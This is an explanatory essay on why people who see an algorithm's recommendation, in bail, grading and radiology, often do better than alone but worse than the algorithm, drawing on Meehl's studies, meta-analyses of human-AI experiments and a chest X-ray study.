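# Why human-plus-algorithm decisions often underperform the algorithm alone

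## The score alone, the person alone and the person with the score

Courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies use algorithms to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date or a disease. In most of these places, a person looks at the algorithm's output and then decides whether to follow it. Psychologists began testing such arrangements in the mid-twentieth century. They often found, and researchers studying newer systems have found again, that people decide better with the algorithm than without it, but worse than if they had simply done what it recommended. There are exceptions, including some in bail and child protection.

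### One decision, step by step

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a man arrested for theft waits for his trial at home or in jail. The court's file lists his age, the charge, his earlier convictions and any court dates he has missed. A program uses some of those facts to compute a risk score. A risk score is a number or category, produced by a fixed rule or a trained model, that estimates how likely an outcome is in one case. Here, it estimates how likely the man is to miss a court date or commit a new offense before trial. His score is 2 out of 6, and the recommendation is to release him.

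A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees the score, but has also read the file, watched the defendant in the courtroom, heard a lawyer describe his job and noticed his brother in the second row. The judge has to weigh the view formed from all this against the score, often quickly and with no formula for doing so. A ruling that goes against the recommendation is an override. The court may learn some weeks later whether a released defendant came back to court, but it never learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have done so.

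A radiologist who sees a machine's reading of a scan goes through much the same sequence, as does a child-protection worker deciding whether a phone call about a family warrants a visit. What the person can add depends largely on private information, meaning facts about the case that the person knows but the algorithm's inputs don't include. The brother in the second row is an example. The man's earlier convictions don't count as private information, however strongly they affect the judge's impression, because the score already reflects them.

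A judge can underweight the score by giving it less influence than its accuracy warrants. A judge can also over-rely on it, following the score where the evidence in the courtroom should have prevailed, which researchers also call automation bias. Double counting is harder for the judge to notice. A judge who is alarmed by old convictions and then sees a high score may treat these as two pieces of evidence, when both rest on the same convictions.

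### Better than the judge, worse than the score

To tell whether the score helps, researchers have to compare the decisions made by the judge alone, by the score alone (the court follows every recommendation), and by the judge who has seen the score and may ignore it. Augmentation means that the judge does better with the score than without it. Synergy is a stricter standard, because the judge with the score must do better than both the judge alone and the score alone.

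An invented example shows how a court can get one without the other. Suppose 100 defendants come up for bail, 30 of them would miss court or commit an offense if released, and somebody could find out afterward which 30.

| Who decides | Jailed, but would have come back without trouble | Released, then missed court or offended | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 27 | 3 | 70 |
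| Score alone | 11 | 9 | 80 |
| Judge with score | 19 | 6 | 75 |

The judge gets 70 decisions right alone and 75 with the score, which is augmentation. It isn't synergy, because a court that followed every recommendation would get 80 right.

The judge with the score gets five fewer cases right than the score alone because of how the judge handles disagreements. Suppose the judge alone and the score differ on 30 defendants, with the judge right about 10 of them and the score right about 20. A judge who always overrode the score in these cases would get 70 right overall, while one who always followed it would get 80. The judge in the table overrides the score in half of these cases, but is no better than chance at choosing which half. Of those 15 overrides, 5 are right and 10 are wrong, so the total is 80 + 5 − 10 = 75.

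For yes-or-no decisions, the number of correct assisted decisions is exactly the number the score gets right, plus the right overrides, minus the wrong ones. The assisted decision therefore beats the score only when more than half of the overrides are right. This can happen even if the judge is less accurate than the score overall. This judge, who is right only 70 times in 100 without help, could in principle reach 90 by overriding the score only in the 10 disagreements where the judge is right. Telling those 10 from the other 20 is difficult and takes private information or a good idea of where the algorithm is weak.

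Counting right decisions also gives equal weight to two errors that most people would not treat alike. A false positive is jailing someone who would have come back, and a false negative is releasing someone who then misses court or commits an offense. Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly clears. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Yerushalmy introduced both terms for medical diagnosis in 1947. In the example, the score has a sensitivity of 70 percent (21 of 30) and a specificity of 84 percent (59 of 70), while the judge with the score has 80 percent and 73 percent. The assisted judge therefore makes three fewer false negatives than the score but eight more false positives. Anyone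 who thinks a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive would prefer the assisted judge to the score, and would rank the judge alone above both.

That ranking is a little unfair to the score, because the court could also avoid false negatives by lowering the cut-off above which it jails people. Each possible cut-off gives one point on a graph that plots the share of defendants who would fail and are correctly flagged against the share of those who would not fail but are flagged anyway. These points form the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the score ranks people across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who would fail has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who would not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.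 A judge who answers only yes or no supplies a single point, so the fair comparison is whether that point lies above or below the score's curve.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

No real court could fill in that table, because when the judge with the score jails 43 of the 100 defendants, nobody can find out which of them would have come back to court. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way.

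Missing outcomes are a particular problem for studying overrides. In the example, 13 of the 15 overrides jailed defendants whom the court would have released on the score alone. Ten of those 13 would have returned to court without trouble, but the court can't observe this because they were in jail. The other two overrides released people against the recommendation, and both returned. The court therefore has results for only two overrides, both correct, although just 5 of the 15 were correct. A judge who learned from that record would become more confident and override more often.

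The people who build the algorithm have the same gap in their data, since they can train it only on defendants whom earlier judges released. If judges released the high-scoring defendants who had a steady job or a relative in court, and neither fact is in the data, then high-scoring defendants in general will look safer than they are. Bail researchers need special methods to get around this. The problem hardly arises in some other settings, such as predicting the grades of students who have already enrolled, which is one reason the older studies of college counselors are still worth reading.

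### What the early studies found

Researchers compared people's predictions with those of formulas before computers existed. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, scored each as 0 or 1 and added up the scores (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). He compared the sums with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists in 1,000 parole cases.

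Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, discussed this study and others like it in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction "clinical" if an expert formed it in the head and "statistical" if it came from a fixed rule based on past frequencies. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces long passages of the book, including its figures for Burgess's study. When the psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the formula. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the formula. Recht gives different figures for the formula, 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure, with the cutoff at ten favorable facts. In both accounts the psychiatrists had an advantage, because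 they could call a case doubtful and drop it from the count, while the formula covered everyone. All 1,000 cases were paroles, so Burgess had no outcomes for men the board kept in prison.

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on which ones qualified, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. Later work has not overturned this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found an average advantage of about 10 percent for the mechanical method. Meehl was more cautious in 1954 than his tally might suggest. The studies covered little besides school or training success, return to crime and recovery from psychosis. The experts' skill was often unknown, and some of the formulas had an advantage because they were tested on the same cases used to set their weights.

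In a study by Theodore Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen from two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score. Counselors had those two numbers plus other test scores, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form and their own interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the grades at .45 for men and .70 for women, and the counselors' at .35 and .69. The differences were not significant, so the counselors got no measurable benefit from their additional information.

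R. S. Melton's study is the one in Meehl's book closest to the bail judge's situation. Fourteen counselors, all graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, predicted the first-year grades of 543 freshmen right after interviewing each one for 45 minutes to an hour. The formula again used only a test score and high school rank. The counselors had both, plus an English test, a checklist of personal problems and a personality form. The formula's average error was significantly smaller than the counselors'. Eleven counselors did worse than the formula, and three did better, but not by a significant margin.

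Melton also tested counselors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own. Their predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was only borderline significant. Seeing the formula's predictions helped the poor predictors enough to match the good ones, so the weaker counselors showed augmentation but no synergy. The study already shows the whole pattern, though its evidence is thin by modern standards and comes from trainees.

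In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished how people collect facts for a clinical prediction from how they combine them. A person may be good at collecting and bad at combining, and Meehl had already come across an example. Skilled readers of interview records rated each record on several fairly complex factors, and a crude index of those ratings correlated at .52 with later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another. But not every human rating is worth collecting. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that parole interviewers' ratings of prisoners in Pennsylvania barely predicted success or failure on parole, with the largest correlation about .06. The rating of a prisoner's potential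 for assault did correlate at .27 with the seriousness of new crimes, but a single fact from the record did better, at .45.

Sawyer's review also covered people who were given the formula's prediction as one more piece of information, and Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, cites it for the finding that the formula alone still did better. Lewis Goldberg, a colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, tested this on the problem of distinguishing psychosis from neurosis using a long personality questionnaire. His rule, which Ganzach (1998) sets out, adds three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracts two. Clinicians who were given the rule's result for each patient, and were free to ignore it, improved somewhat, but none of them matched the rule. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl featured this study prominently in their 1989 review of the field, by which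 time several studies had found the same thing. Researchers had at first thought of the formula as a minimum that any competent clinician would exceed, but Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, wrote that "the floor was a ceiling" on how well clinicians did.

### Why departing from the score costs so much

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, which Recht sets out with an argument from decision theory. If the record is the only information available and predictions are graded on their average over many cases, the best prediction for each person depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same record. Suppose 30 of 100 people with identical records will fail to come back. Predicting "will come back" for all of them is right 70 times. A judge who knows that 30 will fail and tries to pick them out using only the record will, on average,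 correctly pick 9 of the 30 and correctly clear 49 of the other 70, for a total of 58. By treating identical records differently, the judge gets 12 fewer predictions right despite knowing the exact overall rate.

The argument is about the best possible rule, and it assumes that the future resembles the past. A real formula may rest on too few cases or come from another county, and then a person could beat it without any private information. The argument also does not cover a person who has facts beyond the record. Sarbin's and Melton's counselors had such facts and still did not beat the formula, and no theorem explains that. One likely reason is inconsistency. Dawes describes a procedure called bootstrapping, in which a researcher fits a simple formula to a judge's past decisions and uses it in the judge's place. The formula tends to predict outcomes better than the judge does, presumably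 because it applies the judge's policy the same way every time.

Defenders of human judgment have usually replied that experts see patterns in the facts that no weighted sum could capture. Rorer and colleagues tested how much room there is for this by programming a computer to imitate eleven decision makers, some of them members of an imaginary admissions committee. One rejected any applicant with even one weak mark, another looked mainly for signs of strength, and another multiplied the marks together. The researchers then analyzed the decisions as if they did not know the rules. A weighted sum closely reproduced most of the decisions, and its correlation with those made by multiplying marks was still .88. It fit less well when the strategy considered marks one at a time. Complex ways of weighing facts therefore often lead to nearly the same decisions as simple ones. The main exception would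 be a fact that reverses the meaning of the others, but the Oregon group had found hardly any good examples after more than ten years of looking.

Meehl's example of a fact that overturns a prediction is a professor who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A friend would allow for the broken leg, which an actuarial table leaves out. This is still the classic argument for letting people override an algorithm. Meehl accepted that people notice such facts, but he wanted a running count of how often their guesses were right and wrong.

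## When a person with a score can beat the score

Meehl's running count would show whether one expert does better by departing from one formula. Finding out when people in general can beat an algorithm takes many experiments that test people and algorithms separately and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. More than 95 percent of the systems produced assisted decisions, in which a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's output.

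### What 106 experiments found

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the share of images a person classified correctly or the size of the error in a price estimate. To average the results, Vaccaro and her coauthors converted each one into a measure called Hedges' g. This is the difference between the average score of people working with the AI and that of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary from person to person. A small correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

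People with an AI did better than people working alone (average g = +0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the person or the AI (average g = -0.23, 95 percent confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). Melton's weaker counselors showed the same pattern of augmentation without synergy.

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether the AI or the person was better alone. In the 249 comparisons where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). In the other 121, where the person was better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). The overall figure is negative partly because researchers chose tasks that favored the AI about twice as often as tasks that favored the person. The combination is also judged against the higher of the two solo scores, and when those scores are close, this standard is slightly too high because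 the higher score partly reflects luck.

Showing people an AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference to synergy on average, though many designers had hoped it would help people use the AI's output better. The g for synergy was -0.25 with explanations and -0.21 without them, and -0.12 with displayed confidence and -0.29 without it. Explanations may still help in some circumstances. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that explanations mainly help people who find out afterward whether the AI was right.

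The kind of task mattered more. Decision tasks, in which people chose among set options or gave a number, averaged -0.27, while creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, averaged +0.19. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as decision tasks and summarizing social media posts as a creation task. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that a person writing with an AI can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then had to choose between them. Among decision tasks, choices among several categories averaged near zero, but yes-or-no choices, the kind made in bail decisions,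 averaged -0.53.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular court or hospital. About 98 percent of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments and comparisons rather than sampling error. Synergy is fairly common. Of the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone in 140 and worse in 175. Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and in 65 comparisons the researchers had staged the AI's answers. Vaccaro and her coauthors also found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people, which would inflate the +0.64 average. They found no such signs for the -0.23 average.

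The experiments also predate most of today's AI systems, and their results had been improving, from -0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. But the shortfall persisted in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with a g of +0.53 over 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. Explanations are now associated with larger gains over the person alone, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and studies with explanations may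 differ from the others in other ways.

Peng Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely achieves "full complementarity" (abstract quoted in Fitton, 2025, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*). Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they saw it after making a first judgment, perhaps because people who have already committed to an answer are slower to give it up. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain. Clinical studies are hard to compare partly because researchers do not agree on what counts as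 success, as Strong, Rogers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies.

### How often a person has to side with the right one

Some arithmetic helps explain why the sign of the effect depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Suppose people have to decide whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake, and an AI also judges each one. When the person and the AI agree, the person has little reason to change the answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. The accuracy of the assisted decisions is therefore the share of cases where both are right, plus the share where they disagree multiplied by the chance that the person then chooses the right answer.

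Call the AI's accuracy *a* and the person's accuracy *h*, and suppose for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong about a review when the AI is wrong about it. Then both are right in a share *ah* of cases. The AI alone is right in *a*(1 − *h*), and the person alone is right in *h*(1 − *a*). To do as well as the AI, the person has to side with the right one in at least this share of disagreements:

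*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Someone who always followed the AI would reach it exactly, so beating the AI requires exceeding it. This threshold rises as the AI improves.

Vaccaro and her coauthors discuss an experiment with fake reviews in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. If the AI's errors and the person's are independent, both are right on about 40 percent of the reviews (0.73 × 0.55) and they disagree on about 48 percent. The AI is right on 33 percent of all reviews while the person is wrong, and the reverse is true on 15 percent. To match the AI's accuracy, people would therefore have to choose the right answer in about 69 percent of disagreements. Their overall accuracy of 69 percent implies that they did so in only about 60 percent (0.40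 + 0.48 × 0.60 ≈ 0.69).

A person can side correctly 60 percent of the time, better than a coin toss, without any skill at telling good advice from bad. Someone who followed the AI in a random 78 percent of disagreements would also score 69, because random following gives a result between the two accuracies, here 78 percent of the way from 55 to 73. The experiment's result is therefore what we would expect from people who trusted the AI a good deal but could not tell when it was wrong.

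The same researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds, and the outcome was very different. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. There were ten kinds of bird, so two wrong answers could differ, and the formula applies only to photographs where exactly one of the two was right. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, that is about 36 percent of the photographs. To match the better partner, here the person, people had to choose the right answer in 61 percent of these cases. They did so in about 86 percent, assuming they never found the right answer when both first answers were wrong. Following the AI at random could not have produced the 90 percent result, because it never gives a result above 81.

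Vaccaro and her coauthors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but another reason follows from the arithmetic, and it would apply even if both groups judged this equally well. People usually start from their own view and change it when the AI persuades them. In the bird task, someone who never changed their answer would side correctly in 61 percent of the cases that matter, which is exactly the bar, so every correct switch to the AI's answer would be a gain. In the review task, the same person would side correctly in only 31 percent and would have to change many answers to reach the AI's level.

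This also explains why augmentation is so common. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people whose AI adviser is more accurate than they are can improve by always following it. To do better than the AI, they have to know where it goes wrong.

### The experiment behind the example

The numbers come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which tested whether it helps to tell people where an AI tends to fail. The study used 225 online workers and three tasks, the third of which was classifying satellite images, with 25 people in each version of each task. In one version people worked alone, in another they saw the AI's answer, and in the last they saw the answer along with a warning about the kinds of item where the AI did badly. Each person labeled 30 items.

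The researchers made up the AI's answers so that they could control its errors, and they put most of the errors in two small groups of cases. In the review task, the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 reviews shorter than 50 words, and 1 of 5 reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Overall, it was right on 22 of 30 reviews, or 73 percent, but the researchers told participants that it was 90 percent accurate.

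The 69 percent figure seems to come from people who also saw the warnings. Cabrera and his coauthors estimate that this group did between 6 and 22 points better than people working alone, and the midpoint of that range, 14 points, is the difference between 55 and 69. People who saw only the AI's answers gained less, and their overall gain was not significant. So people in this example fell short of the AI even with help that most users of a risk score never get. Unexpectedly, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews that carried them. Most of the gain came from people following the AI more often on reviews without warnings.

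Because the researchers invented the AI's errors, it is more reasonable to assume that those errors were independent of people's errors than it would be with a real model, which tends to fail on items that people also find hard. The assumption could still be wrong, for example if people found short reviews harder to judge than long ones. The estimate that people sided correctly 60 percent of the time also assumes that they kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, and the published averages do not test this.

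### When both make the same mistakes

Outside such an experiment, it is rarely safe to assume that a person and an algorithm make errors independently. A judge and a risk score may both give too much weight to an old conviction, and a blurred scan can lead both a radiologist and an algorithm to the wrong answer. If the two tend to be wrong about the same cases, they disagree less often, and the person has fewer chances to correct the algorithm.

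Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give equations for this. To measure how far errors coincide, mark each case with a 1 if the person is wrong and a 0 if not, do the same for the AI, and compute the correlation ρ between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two are wrong about exactly the same cases. The share of cases that both get wrong is then

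(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*)]

and the share on which they disagree is their two error rates added together, minus twice that amount. Here is what happens to the review example as the correlation rises, with the AI still at 73 percent, the person at 55 and the two together at 69.

| Correlation of errors | Share of cases with disagreement | Correct siding needed to match the AI | Correct siding that gives 69 percent | Best possible accuracy |
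|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 69% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 73% | 63% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 80% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 92% | 74% | 75% |

The last column assumes that the person always chooses correctly between their own answer and the AI's. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they could beat it by 15 points, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the possible gain would be less than 2 points. With these accuracies, the correlation can't exceed about 0.67, at which point the person is wrong about every case the AI gets wrong and can't correct any of its errors.

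The table also shows that information the AI lacks matters so much because it can make the person right in cases where the AI is wrong. Information that only makes the person more accurate on cases the AI already gets right does not raise the best possible accuracy.

The errors of people and machines overlap more on some tasks than on others. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 1,200 photographs distorted to various degrees. Some photographs were easy for all six people who judged them, but at most one of the five networks got them right. Others were easy for most of the networks and hard for people. The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. This correlation describes underlying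 confidence in each possible label, not errors, so it can't be used directly in the table. It suggests, however, that a machine can be a more useful second opinion than another person.

Steyvers and his coauthors found that a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. If the gap in accuracy is large, the weaker partner is rarely right when the stronger one is wrong. They merged the two answers with a statistical model, so nobody had to decide which to believe. People who make that choice themselves can do no better than the best possible combination and will often do worse.

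Guo, Wu and Yiu try to prove that above a certain correlation, no method of combining two answers and two confidence ratings can beat the better partner. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person and a network from the same photograph experiment. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percent in accuracy on average, and pairs above it gained an insignificant 0.3 percent. That difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but there is reason to be cautious about the threshold. Their simple formula, in which the threshold is about equal to the accuracy of two equally accurate partners, holds only when both are close to 50 percent. They apply it to partners who are right 80 percent of the time. They also write that near-perfect partners need errors with almost no correlation, but the formula implies the opposite.

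Another reason to doubt the impossibility result is that it depends on how the paper models confidence. When two equally accurate partners disagree, each is right half the time, so any clue even slightly better than a coin toss should bring some gain, however rare the disagreements are. The paper also states that human-AI teams fail to beat their best member in 70 percent of studies and attributes this figure to the 2024 meta-analysis, but the meta-analysis found this in 56 percent of comparisons for decisions scored by accuracy. The equations for joint errors and disagreements do not share these problems because they follow from the definition of a correlation.

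### Why a perfect reasoner would not lose

The people in the review experiment could have scored 73 percent by copying the AI. They also had their own reading of each review, yet they scored lower. Decision theorists have shown that extra information can't, on average, leave someone who reasons perfectly worse off.

I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In the argument, a perfect reasoner who receives a free piece of evidence can choose the best action for each thing the evidence might show. The reasoner can always keep the plan that was best without the evidence, and changes it only where a change is expected to help.

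In the bail example, 30 of 100 defendants would fail if released. A court that knows only this and counts both kinds of error equally should release everyone, and it will be right 70 times. The score flags 32 defendants, of whom 21 would fail, and clears 68, of whom 59 would not. A perfect reasoner who sees the score jails the flagged group, since most of them would fail, releases the rest, and is right 80 times. If only 10 of the 32 would fail, with the total still at 30, the reasoner would release everyone and be right only 70 times.

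Good's argument also applies to a judge who starts with the score and then gets free evidence by looking around the courtroom. The judge should be right at least 80 times, and more often if anything in the courtroom is a good enough reason to depart from the score. A perfect reasoner with both sources can therefore do no worse, on average, than either source alone.

The proof concerns only what the reasoner expects, so people with false beliefs about the score can expect to gain from it and still lose. It also assumes exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the proof does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that a defendant's chance of failing is between 20 and 60 percent. Finally, the proof assumes that the evidence is free. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual view that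 apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Reading thirty hotel reviews carefully takes effort, and Cabrera and his coauthors paid participants a flat two dollars, with no bonus for accuracy.

If people with a score do worse than the score alone, by more than bad luck can explain, then either they misused the information, using it well took more time or effort than it was worth to them, or they had a different goal from the one the researchers measured.

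### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

People misuse an AI's advice when they follow it too often or too rarely, or when they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing real people with two perfect reasoners. The first sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Its performance is the best that a person choosing between the two answers could achieve. The second must follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but picks the best cases for doing so. The gap between the two reasoners is the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall, and the gap between the second reasoner and the real people is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

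With enough evidence in the courtroom, a perfect reasoner in the invented bail judge's place would make 90 right decisions, the most possible. If that reasoner had to override the score 15 times, as the judge did, 10 overrides would be right and five wrong, leaving 85 right decisions. The judge made only 75, losing five by overriding too often and another ten by overriding in the wrong cases.

Guo and her coauthors applied this to three published experiments. One, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews, as Cabrera's did. In every version of the task, participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI. Even the perfect reasoner did only slightly better than the AI, because people's own answers added almost no information. Such an experiment can show whether people learn to follow a better adviser, but it could hardly show synergy.

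The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI somewhat more often than they should have, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. This helps explain why showing people an AI's explanations has done so little on average. An explanation that makes an AI more persuasive in general leads people to follow it more often, but these participants needed help telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the explanations did not provide that.

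In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. With the AI's help, their probability estimates were more accurate than those of people without it, but their yes-or-no answers were only about as accurate. Evidently, people lost some of the information when they turned an estimate into a choice. In all three experiments, the researchers probably overestimated somewhat how well a perfect reasoner could do, because they calculated this from the same answers they were evaluating. A more conservative calculation led to the same conclusions.

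A perfect reasoner would also have done very well in Cabrera's review experiment. Participants who got the warnings read that the AI was right only 40 percent of the time on short reviews and 20 percent of the time on reviews full of exclamation marks. When there are two possible answers, an adviser who is right 20 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 percent of the time, because you can do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on those two groups would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 reviews, or 87 percent, without reading any of them. The participants with the warnings were right about 69 percent of the time. Even a participant who believed the false claim that the AI was 90 percent accurate, and so copied it throughout, would have been right 73 percent of the time.

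People in courts and hospitals have more reason to pursue a goal other than accuracy than people judging hotel reviews, whom the researchers asked only for correct labels. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very harmful errors, as in bail or radiology. The invented bail judge, who jailed more people than the score recommended, may be acting reasonably if false negatives matter more than false positives. To tell such a judge from one who misuses the score, researchers have to know how the judge weighs the two kinds of error and set the score's cut-off to match.

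## How radiologists weigh a machine's reading against their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked professional radiologists how likely each possible disease on a chest X-ray was and whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up for it. They asked both questions because a yes-or-no decision alone doesn't show whether a person misjudged the evidence or feared one kind of error more than the other. They used the answers to work out how much weight the radiologists gave to an AI's reading and how much to their own.

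### 227 radiologists and 324 patients

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals and 33 from a hospital group in Vietnam. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several findings from the image alone.

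Radiologists usually also have a clinical history that the algorithm lacks, with the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the likely cause, while cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

In the experiment's two-by-two design, radiologists read some X-rays with nothing else, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history and some with both. Beforehand, they studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a quiz on how the tool worked. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent said the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

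The researchers used three versions of the experiment because each had a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. This allowed a fair comparison of averages, but no radiologist read the same X-ray both with and without the AI. In the second, the 33 Vietnamese radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Remembering the first reading was not a problem, since the second was meant to build on it, but any change could have come from the AI or from looking a second time. The three versions gave similar results.

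Judging who was right was harder because many chest findings have no definitive test. Doctors order the tests that do exist mainly when a radiologist has already seen something, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers instead had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 percent. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, so a radiologist who correctly saw something the panel missed would count as wrong.

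### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. The best formula for combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's lacked.

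The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose readings count as correct. When the researchers replaced the five Mount Sinai specialists' readings with the average of the participants' unassisted readings, the AI did better than only 43 to 48 percent of the radiologists. That standard may favor the participants, who may share habits, just as the original may favor radiologists who read X-rays the way the specialists do. The claim that most of these radiologists should have copied the AI therefore depends on how accurate the specialists were.

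Radiologists paid attention to the AI. When they could see its probabilities, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent. But their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdict. Their average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the AI and 0.003 larger with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Reading with the AI also took about 4 percent longer.

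The clinical history reduced the average error by 4 percent. This gain was small, and it was not significant in cases where the specialists clearly favored one answer, but it suggests that the radiologists' private information was useful. The AI's average effect stayed near zero under most changes to the standard. The AI helped slightly when the researchers used the specialists' average probability as the standard without rounding it to yes or no, and hurt slightly when they used the participants' own readings of the X-ray alone.

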